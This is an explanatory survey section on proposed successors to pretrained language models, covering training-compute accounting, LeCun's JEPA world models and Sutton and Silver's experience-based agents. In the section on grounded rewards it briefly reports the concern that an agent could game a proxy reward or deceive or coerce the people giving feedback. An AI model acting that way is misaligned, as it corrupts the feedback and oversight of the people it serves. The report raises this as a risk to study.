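# Proposed successors to the pretrained language model, and whether they would start from zero or reuse it

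## What it means to build on a pretrained language model, or to start again

A pretrained language model is a large neural network that developers first train to predict text at scale and then adapt to other uses, such as answering questions or writing software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Researchers in several programmes, some well funded, expect a different kind of system to replace them. Calling such a system a "fresh start" can have two easily confused meanings. It can mean that the successor takes nothing from existing models, or that spending on computing starts over at a new amount.

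### Pretraining and its cost

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. A new network starts with random weights and produces noise. In pretraining, the developer's software feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well and is called a "base model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The results of pretraining are stored in the weights,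 which can be copied as a file and used without repeating the training.

Researchers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. (With "per second" added, the same unit measures a chip's speed.) Dollars make a poor yardstick because chip prices change and two companies may pay different prices for identical runs, whereas the number of operations belongs to the run itself. The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to training compute, so the European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, had to explain how to count it. For a large language model that uses all its weights on every token, a good approximation is

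C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) when a token passes forward through the network, and roughly four more when the software works backwards to find the corrections. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

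Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate the compute used by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. One model in the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Both examples fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones only above that level.

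Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI, converts FLOP back into money by dividing them by the speed the chips actually reach and multiplying the resulting hours by the hourly price. It assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pretraining but 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

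### Training on top of old weights

Before selling a base model, developers train it further ("post-training") on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning that rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies, such as a correct sum or working code. Post-training adjusts the weights set during pretraining. Later updates mostly work the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers keeping large models current by continual fine-tuning, without repeating the full pretraining.

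*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, during which OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Leading developers then began adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. This claim does not come from OpenAI, but it is consistent with developers building several generations of products on one set of pretrained weights.

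### Two questions, with invented numbers

The first question about a proposed successor is whether it inherits anything from existing models. Its compute requirement, the training compute its method needs to reach a given level of ability, is a separate question. A change of method is a reset if the old compute requirement no longer applies, and the new requirement can be higher or lower.

Suppose that an existing model took 100 units of compute to pretrain and that four systems all reach the same, higher level of ability.

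| Imaginary system | Starting weights | Inherited compute | New compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal newcomer | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Costly newcomer | Random | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lightly trained heir | Copied | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Heavily trained heir | Copied | 100 | 150 | 250 |

The two new systems reuse equally little of the old model, but one needs a thousand times as much compute as the other. The heavily trained system that starts from copied weights still needs more new compute than the old model took. So knowing how much a system reuses doesn't tell us how much new compute it needs, or the reverse. This comparison assumes that the systems have the same abilities. A system that needs one unit of compute but can only play chess wouldn't show how much compute it takes to replace a language model.

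Some models have reportedly taken more compute to train after pretraining than during it. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor, which makes software for programmers, reports that it reused its previous pretrained model, scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold, and spent more compute on post-training than the base model's pretraining had taken. It gives no FLOP figures, so this rests on the company's word. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute went into additional training on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's original training, which is the natural reading, the additional training used between five and six times as much compute as the original.

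EU regulators have had to make a similar distinction. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The lightly trained successor falls well below that threshold, and the heavily trained one is far above it.

Cursor also says that it is training a much larger model "from scratch" with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. The phrase can be confusing, because in industry usage it normally means new random weights and a familiar method. Such a model copies no weights, but it isn't a reset, because the old relation between compute and ability should still roughly hold. A new learning method could also start from copied weights and then improve along a quite different curve.

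The curves relating compute to performance already differ between transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, as Steven Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the successor will be brain-like, expects a far larger reset with the next design, after which today's curves would be "just irrelevant". He expects the successor to start from random weights and to need far less compute, but someone could accept either claim without the other.

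### How past compute can carry over

Copying weights is the most direct way to reuse a model and also the most restrictive. A weight has a meaning only at its place in a particular network, and a network with a different layout may have no corresponding place for it. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how large projects have dealt with this. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the code and the game environment. To avoid restarting, they used a technique they called surgery, which converted the trained network into certain larger ones. Surgery fails for some other changes in design, such as moving from a network without memory to one that carries a memory from step to step, or from a network that chooses actions to one that estimates how much each action is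 worth.

A developer can instead keep the old model whole. It may become a fixed part of the new system, for example to turn a written instruction into numbers that a new network can use, or it may act as a guide, proposing candidates for a search or showing a learner what to do. Guidance is much easier to transfer between designs than weights are, since the learner needs only the teacher's outputs. Agarwal and colleagues set three conditions for a useful method of guidance: the learner must not depend on the teacher's architecture, it must stop relying on the teacher as training proceeds, and the method must take less computation than training from zero. In kickstarting, one of the methods they examine, the learner pursues rewards but is also penalized for departing from the teacher's choices, and the penalty shrinks over time. The teacher no longer has a role by the end of training, so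 someone who inspected only the finished network might well conclude that it had started from zero.

Copying a pretrained model's weights, keeping the model as a component, and using it as a guide are all reuse in the strict sense. Past compute can also carry over more loosely. For example, a network with a quite different design can learn from training data that old models produce.

Existing language models can also help with the research that leads to a successor. Byrnes grants that they will probably be useful in finding the new method, but he puts them in the same category as Google or PyTorch, a standard programming library. Others expect AI agents to make the discovery. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a sceptical position that present architectures lack the capacity to invent the ones that would surpass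 them. The contribution of existing models to this research is hard to quantify, but it may matter a great deal. Most R&D compute spending goes on work other than final training runs (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*), so a successor could be expensive to find even if it were cheap to train.

Finally, a successor could reuse the chips. Data centres built for language models can run other programs, though how efficiently depends on how well the new method suits hardware designed to multiply large tables of numbers. Byrnes expects that when the successor he envisions arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human level and human speed. On that view, a system that used no content from language models could still benefit greatly from the industry that grew up around them.

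Official FLOP counts cover only some of these routes. When the Commission assesses the largest models, it includes the compute behind any copied weights and the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples. But developers may leave out compute used to generate public synthetic data, to train a teacher model whose outputs the new model imitates, to train models that score answers during reinforcement learning, or to run experiments that contributed only lessons to human researchers. These exclusions may be sensible for a regulator, but they make a low reported figure weak evidence that a system inherited little.

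### The four programmes, and why forecasters should care

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues for world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, usually in response to an action. His version predicts an abstract representation of the situation instead of every pixel or word. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue for agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions rather than from human text. The brain-inspired programme aims to build learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Byrnes has made the case for expecting it to succeed, but he hopes it won't until researchers know how to make the result safe. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, argues for program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that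 reproduces a handful of examples.

Anyone who forecasts AI from compute takes a position on these proposals, even by ignoring them. Sarma and colleagues explain in their review for the RAND Corporation (which language models drafted and researchers then checked and revised) that such forecasts typically estimate when the available compute will reach a reference point, often the brain's estimated computing capacity. This method assumes that trends will continue, and it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

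The invented systems show how much this matters. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If it keeps growing fivefold a year, and the largest run anyone can afford today is 100 units, the costly newcomer becomes affordable in about 17 months. The heavily trained heir is about three months away for a company that already has the old weights, and about seven months away for one that must first pay for the pretraining. The frugal newcomer became affordable nearly three years ago. If nobody has built it, the reason is not a lack of compute, so a forecaster can't predict when someone will find the method by extending the compute trend.

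## World models that predict in representation space

Yann LeCun does not expect text prediction to lead to human-level intelligence at any scale. He proposes systems that learn how the world behaves mainly by watching it, and that choose actions by predicting their results. Researchers, many of them working with him, have since built versions of the main components. So far these handle short tasks, mostly in simulation.

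### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines can learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it largely by observation. He also asked how they can reason and plan by methods compatible with gradient-based learning, the gradual correction of weights used in pretraining, and how they can represent what they perceive and intend at several levels of abstraction and several time scales. He proposed an architecture but did not claim to have built it. In an interview for ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he compared the paper to a call for building rockets that gives the basic principles but not the details.

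LeCun's best-known argument compares the data a child takes in through the eyes with the text used to train a language model. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he put the training text of the largest language models at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times as much as the text. In talks the following year he used 2 megabytes a second for the optic nerves and about 10¹⁴ bytes for the text, which made the two totals roughly equal. From either version he concludes that a small child sees at least as much data as a person could read in 100,000 years, and that text therefore probably lacks much of what the child knows about the physical world.

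Critics can object that bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, whereas text contains only what people thought worth writing down, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without visual data. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to predict. But later work from his own programme makes the byte count look less decisive. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times as many hours as the four-year-old has been awake. The model still needs a photograph of each stage of the task to move a cup across a table. A defender can fairly say that the child also touches and moves things, and that V-JEPA 2 is small by current standards, but then the child's advantage isn't mainly the amount of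 visual data.

LeCun also argues that errors must accumulate in a model that produces one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, an answer of *n* tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, that probability is 37 percent for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent for one of 5,000. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent and permanent. A language model can correct an earlier step, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards it for reaching the right final answer. Errors can also accumulate in LeCun's world models, which feed each prediction back in as the input for the next. Assran and colleagues list this accumulation among the reasons their model has trouble planning far ahead.

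His objection to predicting raw video has better support. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame. Much of a frame is also unpredictable but irrelevant detail, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, and a model trained to predict pixels has to use capacity on it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, analysed the choice mathematically. In their account, a compact representation loses some information about the future but takes fewer examples to learn well. Predicting the raw input loses no information but has the largest error from limited data. In their experiments, prediction in representation space held up better when the observations contained unpredictable material and when the planning tasks were hard. Critics could reply that error from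 limited data shrinks as the data grow, so someone with enough video might do just as well by predicting pixels. We can't work out how much video would be enough from this analysis, because it gives only upper limits on the error.

### How the training signal works

LeCun's main building block is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers that a network converts an input into. A JEPA predicts the list that its own encoder will produce for the next image, whereas a video generator predicts the image itself.

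The simplest recent version comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*. It has two networks. The encoder turns the current image *o*ₜ into a representation *z*ₜ of 192 numbers. The predictor takes *z*ₜ and the action *a*ₜ, such as a movement of a robot arm, and outputs a guess *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ at the representation of the next image. The software then runs the encoder on the image that really came next and measures how far the guess was off:

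*z*ₜ = enc(*o*ₜ)

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖²

The double bars stand for distance. If a representation had only two numbers, and the guess were (0.4, 1.1) and the actual representation were (0.5, 0.9), the loss would be 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Training changes the weights of both networks to reduce this loss across many recorded steps.

Because the loss isn't computed on pixels, the encoder can discard unpredictable details. If the exact flutter of a leaf has no effect on *z*, failing to predict it doesn't increase the loss. LeCun wants the encoder to have this freedom, but it also creates the method's main technical problem.

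### Representation collapse and its remedies

An encoder could assign the same list of numbers to every image. The predictor could then output that list whatever the action, and the loss would be exactly zero, but the network would be useless because its representations would carry no information about the images. This is called representation collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a partial form, in which the representations still differ but only along a few dimensions. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way because its targets are fixed by the recorded images.

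Assran and colleagues prevent collapse with a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly and supplies the targets. Its weights are a moving average of the main encoder's recent weights. Training corrections don't flow through the copy (a "stop-gradient"), so training can't reduce the loss directly by moving the target toward the prediction. This worked for V-JEPA 2 over 252,000 training steps, but a constant output would still give zero loss, so the formula itself doesn't rule out collapse. Maes and colleagues note that theorists have only a limited understanding of why this works.

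Another remedy adds terms to the loss that reward variety. VICReg, a method from LeCun's group, penalises the network when a number in the representation varies too little across examples, and when two of the numbers carry the same information. PLDM, an earlier world model trained from pixels, builds on this and has seven loss terms and six weightings to tune. Trying every combination of ten values for each weighting would take a million training runs. Maes and colleagues found that several of PLDM's terms rise and fall erratically during training.

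Balestriero and LeCun replaced these devices with a single term called SIGReg. It pushes the representations of a batch of examples toward an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at the centre and spreads equally in every direction. They chose this shape because the developer doesn't know in advance which tasks the representation will serve. If the cloud is stretched along some directions and flat along others, a simple predictor built on it will always do worse on some task than it would with an even cloud. They prove that among all distributions with the same total spread, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this error for the predictors they study.

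Testing whether points in 192 dimensions form such a cloud is hard, so SIGReg tests one dimension at a time. It draws random directions (1,024 of them in LeWorldModel), projects all the points onto each, and measures how far each resulting row of numbers departs from a bell curve. The average departure becomes the penalty. A theorem of Cramér and Wold justifies the shortcut: if the projections match in every direction, the whole cloud matches. The full loss then has two terms,

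loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg,

and λ is the only weighting that needs tuning. A collapsed encoder, whose points all sit in one place, now pays a large penalty.

Balestriero and LeCun tried the method on more than 60 network designs and report stable training up to 1.8 billion weights. After training on ImageNet images without their labels, a frozen encoder with a linear classifier on top reached 79 percent accuracy on ImageNet, which is respectable but not a record. Encoders they trained from zero on a modest set of galaxy photographs also classified galaxies better than encoders that others had pretrained on huge collections of ordinary images. For a sufficiently unusual subject, training a small model from zero on the right data may work better than reusing a large one.

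SIGReg guarantees that representations vary, but not that the variation is useful. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) found this in *H-JEPA* when they moved from simulations with a fixed background to DROID, a collection of videos of people steering robot arms in many different rooms. A room hardly changes during a clip, so it is easier to predict than anything else in the video. Their encoder recorded the room and discarded the robot. The representations were well spread out because the rooms differ, but the resulting plans were no better than leaving the arm still. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a third loss term, which requires a small network to infer the action taken between two successive representations. This forces the encoder to keep track of the arm. The fix is sensible, but it shows that the two-term loss was not enough the first time it was used on varied real video.

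### Planning by searching over actions

A trained JEPA predicts consequences, and a separate procedure has to turn those predictions into behaviour. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The encoder converts the current image and the goal image into representations, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted end state lies closest to the goal:

*a*\* = the sequence *a*₁, …, *a*_H that minimises ‖*ẑ*_H − *z*_goal‖²

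Here *H* is the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many random action sequences, uses the predictor to simulate each one, and keeps those predicted to end nearest the goal. It then draws a new batch similar to those it kept, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the beginning of the best plan before the camera takes a new picture and the planner starts again, which keeps the robot from following a faulty prediction for long.

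The world model's weights stay fixed throughout, and nobody specifies a reward. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, regards this separation of the model from the goal as the main appeal of world models. When the task changes, a planner with a world model only needs a new goal, while an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning must be retrained.

The difficulty is distance. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible action sequences, and the predictions get worse as they build on one another. Cui and colleagues give a bound for the second effect. For a plan of *T* steps, the loss in the chance of reaching the goal, compared with the best possible plan, is at most

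2 × *T* × *c* × √*R*,

where *R* is the training error of the world model and *c* a constant that depends on the environment. The guaranteed quality of a plan therefore falls in proportion to its length, and a developer who wants to plan ten times as far with the same guarantee must cut *R* a hundredfold. The result assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, which is generous to the planner.

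### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

V-JEPA 2, which Meta developed while LeCun worked there, is the largest test of the approach on real hardware. The first stage of training used 22 million videos and images and no action data. Meta cut video clips into small blocks, hid some of them, and trained an encoder of just over a billion weights, together with a small predictor, to predict the representations of the hidden blocks.

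The resulting encoder is good at recognising movement. With a small classifier on top, it identified 77.3 percent of actions on Something-Something v2, a benchmark of short clips of people handling objects, against 69.7 percent for the best competing encoder that Assran and colleagues tested in the same way. In a test of predicting which action would begin one second later in kitchen videos, the right answer was among the model's top five predictions 39.7 percent of the time, up from 27.6 percent for the previous best system. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. Increasing the encoder's size from 300 million to a billion weights raised average accuracy across six recognition benchmarks by only 1.5 points.

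For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of DROID video and the recorded positions of the arm. They then ran the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), on arms of the same type in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, without collecting any further data there. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot behaviour and which they had also trained on DROID. In the second laboratory only, they also compared it with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they had adapted to predict the results of arm movements.

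| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
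| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

These results are encouraging for a system that had never operated in those laboratories, but each task was tried only ten times in each one. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. V-JEPA 2-AC also did much better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, although the longer task includes a grasp. Small samples may explain part of this difference, and help from the experimenters probably explains some of the rest. For pick-and-place, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. The planner predicted only one step ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked, because the model has to infer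 from the picture which way the arm will move.

V-JEPA 2-AC differs most sharply from pixel prediction in speed. On the same graphics card, it took 16 seconds to choose one action, while Cosmos, which predicts pixels, took about 4 minutes, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 steps, so the arm needs close to five minutes of computation with V-JEPA 2-AC and well over an hour with Cosmos. This is good evidence that searching through generated video takes a lot of computation, but weaker evidence about which kind of model represents the scene better. Nvidia did not build Cosmos for this use, Assran and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, and the time limit allowed it far fewer candidates.

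Generative world models still get most of the field's attention. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 200 papers, 163 of which present a working system. It classes 63 of those systems as diffusion models, which build up images from noise, 37 as models that generate the future piece by piece, as a language model does, and only five as JEPAs. The survey leaves out work that learns representations without actions, so it undercounts JEPAs. A generative model produces something a person can look at, so it can serve as a game, a driving simulator or a training ground for other systems. A JEPA can't do this without an added decoder. The typical failures of generative models are also visible, since objects vanish, rooms change shape during long sequences, and the same action has different effects at different times. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures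 to the models learning which images tend to follow which, rather than the laws that govern the scene. A JEPA is no more certain to have learned physical laws, and its errors are harder to see.

### LeWorldModel: training everything from pixels

V-JEPA 2-AC uses an encoder trained on a great deal of video, and several other JEPA planners use encoders from existing vision models. LeWorldModel instead starts from random weights and trains its encoder and predictor together on recordings of the environment it will act in. It has 15 million weights, and Maes and colleagues report that it trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip. It resembles the frugal newcomer in the earlier invented example, but it has nothing like the abilities of the system it would replace.

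Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, moving a two-jointed arm to a given position, pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), and moving a cube with a robot arm. Its success rate on Push-T was 18 percent higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM, a planner built on a pretrained image encoder, on Push-T and the two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task, which is the most visually complex. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, largely because it represents an image with about 200 times fewer units.

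It did worst on the easiest task, moving a dot between two rooms, where both rivals beat it. Maes and colleagues suspect the cause is SIGReg, the guard against collapse, which is meant to spread the representations over 192 dimensions when the dot's position needs only two. If they are right, SIGReg does some harm wherever the world is much simpler than the representation.

Maes and colleagues also borrowed a test from developmental psychology, where researchers measure how long infants look at impossible events. They altered recordings so that an object jumped to a random place or changed colour, then measured the model's prediction error. The error rose sharply for the jumps in all three environments, but the rise for colour changes was smaller and not statistically significant. So the model had learned that objects don't teleport, at least in the environments it was trained on. They acknowledge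 that planning works only over short horizons, and that training needs recordings with labelled actions that cover the environment well.

### H-JEPA: planning at several time scales

In 2022, LeCun proposed a hierarchical JEPA to address short planning horizons. It would plan the broad stages of a task before the details, as a person planning a trip thinks about the train before individual steps. Zhang and colleagues published a working version in October 2026.

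Their H-JEPA adds further JEPAs on top of LeWorldModel. Each added level has its own encoder, which takes in the representations from the level below, and its own predictor, which covers twice as much time per step as the one below. All levels train together. Planning goes from the top down. The top level searches for a coarse plan that leads to the goal, and the first predicted state in that plan becomes the goal for the level below. Each level repeats this until the bottom level outputs actual movements.

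The gain was largest on Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze that a four-legged body must navigate using images. The single-level model succeeded in 18 percent of attempts, the two-level model in 39 percent and the three-level model in 73 percent, while using less computation to plan. Adding a fourth level lowered the rate to 63 percent, though the margins of error for the three-level and four-level models overlap.

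Zhang and colleagues investigated why it works. The ant's legs swing quickly and are hard to predict far ahead, while its position in the maze changes slowly, so the higher levels dropped the pose of the legs and kept the position. This helps with planning. In the bottom level's representation, almost every distant point of the maze is equally far from the goal, so the planner can't tell which way to go. At the higher levels, the distance grows smoothly along the corridors. But a better measure of distance isn't enough. When the bottom level of the three-level model planned alone, using distance to the goal in the top level's representation, it succeeded only 22 percent of the time. Breaking the route into stages was also necessary but not sufficient, since a rival hierarchy that used one shared representation for all its levels reached only a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate in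 this maze.

On Push-T, two levels matched or beat one, but the three-level model did poorly however much computation the planner had. The likely cause is a lack of data. Training a higher level takes longer clips, and the Push-T recordings are short, so the three-level model could use only 58 percent of the transitions that the single-level model learned from. With four levels, the figure was 14 percent. More long recordings might fix this, but another limitation may be harder to fix. In the manipulation tasks, the kind of work people most want robots for, nothing moves much faster than anything else, and the higher levels showed little sign of forming more abstract representations.

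All these success rates come from simulation. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues had only the DROID recordings, so they compared the planned movements with the path the human operator had taken, without running the plans on a robot. H-JEPA's plans came closer to the human path than the single-level model's did.

In November 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University examined H-JEPA's planner in *WARP-JEPA*. They found that the search took up around 97 percent of the running time on the longer tasks, and that an episode could take a minute and a half on one of Nvidia's H200 chips. On Push-T, the search found plans whose predicted end state lay much closer to the goal than those of a learned alternative, yet it succeeded less often, 42 percent of the time against 48. A planner that searches hard enough will find actions whose results the world model wrongly predicts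 to be good. Li and colleagues left the world models unchanged and replaced the search with networks that propose a few dozen plans at once, partly by imitating the recorded behaviour. The world model is then used to pick the best plan. This made episodes 10 to 19 times faster on the longer tasks and raised success by up to 33 percentage points.

That improvement indicates that the world models contained more useful knowledge than the original planner used. It also counts somewhat against LeCun's broader picture, in which a system reasons by optimising its actions against its own predictions, because behaviour here improved with less optimisation and more imitation.

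### How far this is from general ability

The three problems LeCun posed in 2022 are a fair standard for judging these models. The first is learning by observation, and V-JEPA 2 shows that video without labels or actions can provide most of what a simple robot controller needs. The second is planning by methods compatible with gradient-based learning, which works in small simulated worlds but has the weakness that Li and colleagues identified. The third is representing the world at several levels of abstraction, which H-JEPA does where the environment has clearly separated fast and slow parts.

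These planners handle a far narrower range of tasks than a language model, and the experiments weren't designed to show otherwise. They move a cup, a block, a cube or a simulated body toward a state given in advance as an image. They can't take a goal in words, which both Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues leave to future work, and the tasks last minutes at most. Oh lists hierarchical reasoning, long-horizon planning and the ability to form one's own goals among the unsolved problems for world models generally. Someone who already accepts LeCun's argument can reasonably see these results as early steps in the right direction, but the results give others little reason to expect that a larger JEPA would write software or prove theorems, because nobody has yet shown one making progress on such tasks.

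### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). He announced that it would aim for systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason, and can plan complex sequences of actions. According to press reports in March 2026, it raised about $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investment shows that investors take the programme seriously, but it isn't evidence that the method works. The money will pay for much larger experiments than a maze.

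H-JEPA is one of the company's publications. All five authors list AMI as an affiliation, including LeCun and Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta, and they have released the code. The paper relates to the company's promise of planning but does not cover persistent memory. H-JEPA names control of a physical robot as a next step.

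## Agents that learn from their own experience

LeCun's world models learn mostly from recordings, and a person gives them each goal as a picture. Richard Sutton and David Silver instead want agents to learn mainly by acting and receiving rewards. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping found reinforcement learning, and Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Each now has a company devoted to this approach. Their best results come from games, and they and their critics disagree mainly about how far those results extend beyond games.

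### Why human data might set a limit

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers will soon have used up the human data that can still improve a strong model. They also argue that human data can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They cite no measurement for their claim that progress from human data is slowing, but their second argument doesn't depend on that claim.

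Silver and Sutton see the same limit in human judgement. If people rate a model's answer before anyone acts on it, the model can't learn a better strategy that the raters fail to recognise as better. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which measure consequences. For example, someone who bakes a cake and reports how it tasted is giving grounded feedback, even though the judgement is still human, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging.

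To make this work for a general assistant, Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that chooses which measurements count as reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then revise that choice based on the user's later satisfaction. A small amount of human data would then steer a large amount of independent learning. But a measurement only stands in for what the user wants. Shaking a phone, for example, also raises the step count. Silver and Sutton reply that people can adjust a bad reward once they notice its effects, though they concede that this guarantees nothing. Byrnes objected in 2025 that a capable enough agent could raise its reward by deceiving or coercing the people who give the feedback.

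The essay does not require agents to start from zero. It predicts that they will learn "predominantly" from experience, but it allows them to use a language model's computations while planning. One of its main examples, the theorem prover AlphaProof, began by learning from human proofs. The essay criticizes relying on imitation alone, and developers who add reinforcement learning to pretrained models have already accepted much of this criticism.

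In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton went further, saying that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so the system has nothing to learn from during use. Patel suggested that a language model could still be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that prior knowledge has to be about something that later evidence can confirm or refute. He accepted that a system looking for a proof has a goal, but said that a machine can calculate consequences in mathematics, whereas it has to discover them in the physical world.

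Sutton's case against starting from text is weakest where it relies on a definition of a goal. Much of the training text describes what happens when someone does something, such as dropping a glass or changing a line of code, so a model that predicts the text well has learned something about consequences. An agent built on that model can try the action and see whether the result matches the model's prediction. Sutton could still be right that text is a poor foundation, but it would take an experiment to show that.

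### How an agent improves its own estimates

An agent receives a number called the reward after each action. It tries to maximise the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards a little less. Most rewards arrive long after the actions that led to them, so the agent also learns to estimate the total reward that will follow from each situation, which is called the situation's value.

It could wait until the end of a task to correct these estimates. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, corrects them at every step by using the next estimate:

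*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α × [*r* + γ × *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *s*′ the next one, *r* the reward received in between, γ the discount on later rewards and α the size of the correction. Suppose an agent expects 5 points from its current position. It makes a move, gains 1 point, and reaches a position from which it expects 6 more. With γ at 0.9, the estimate based on this move is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 points for the first position, which is 1.4 more than the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the agent raises the old estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 5.14.

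The agent learned before the game was over, without anyone supplying the correct answer. But it corrected one estimate using another, which may itself be wrong. Only the rewards tie the estimates to real outcomes, and when rewards are rare, their effect takes many repetitions to reach the estimates for early moves.

Long tasks would be impractical if an agent had to choose every muscle movement or keystroke separately, so Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed "options" in 1999. An option is a learned skill that consists of a way of choosing actions and a condition for stopping. For example, a robot's "go to the lift" option ends when the robot reaches the lift. The agent can also learn a model of each option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will gain or lose on the way.

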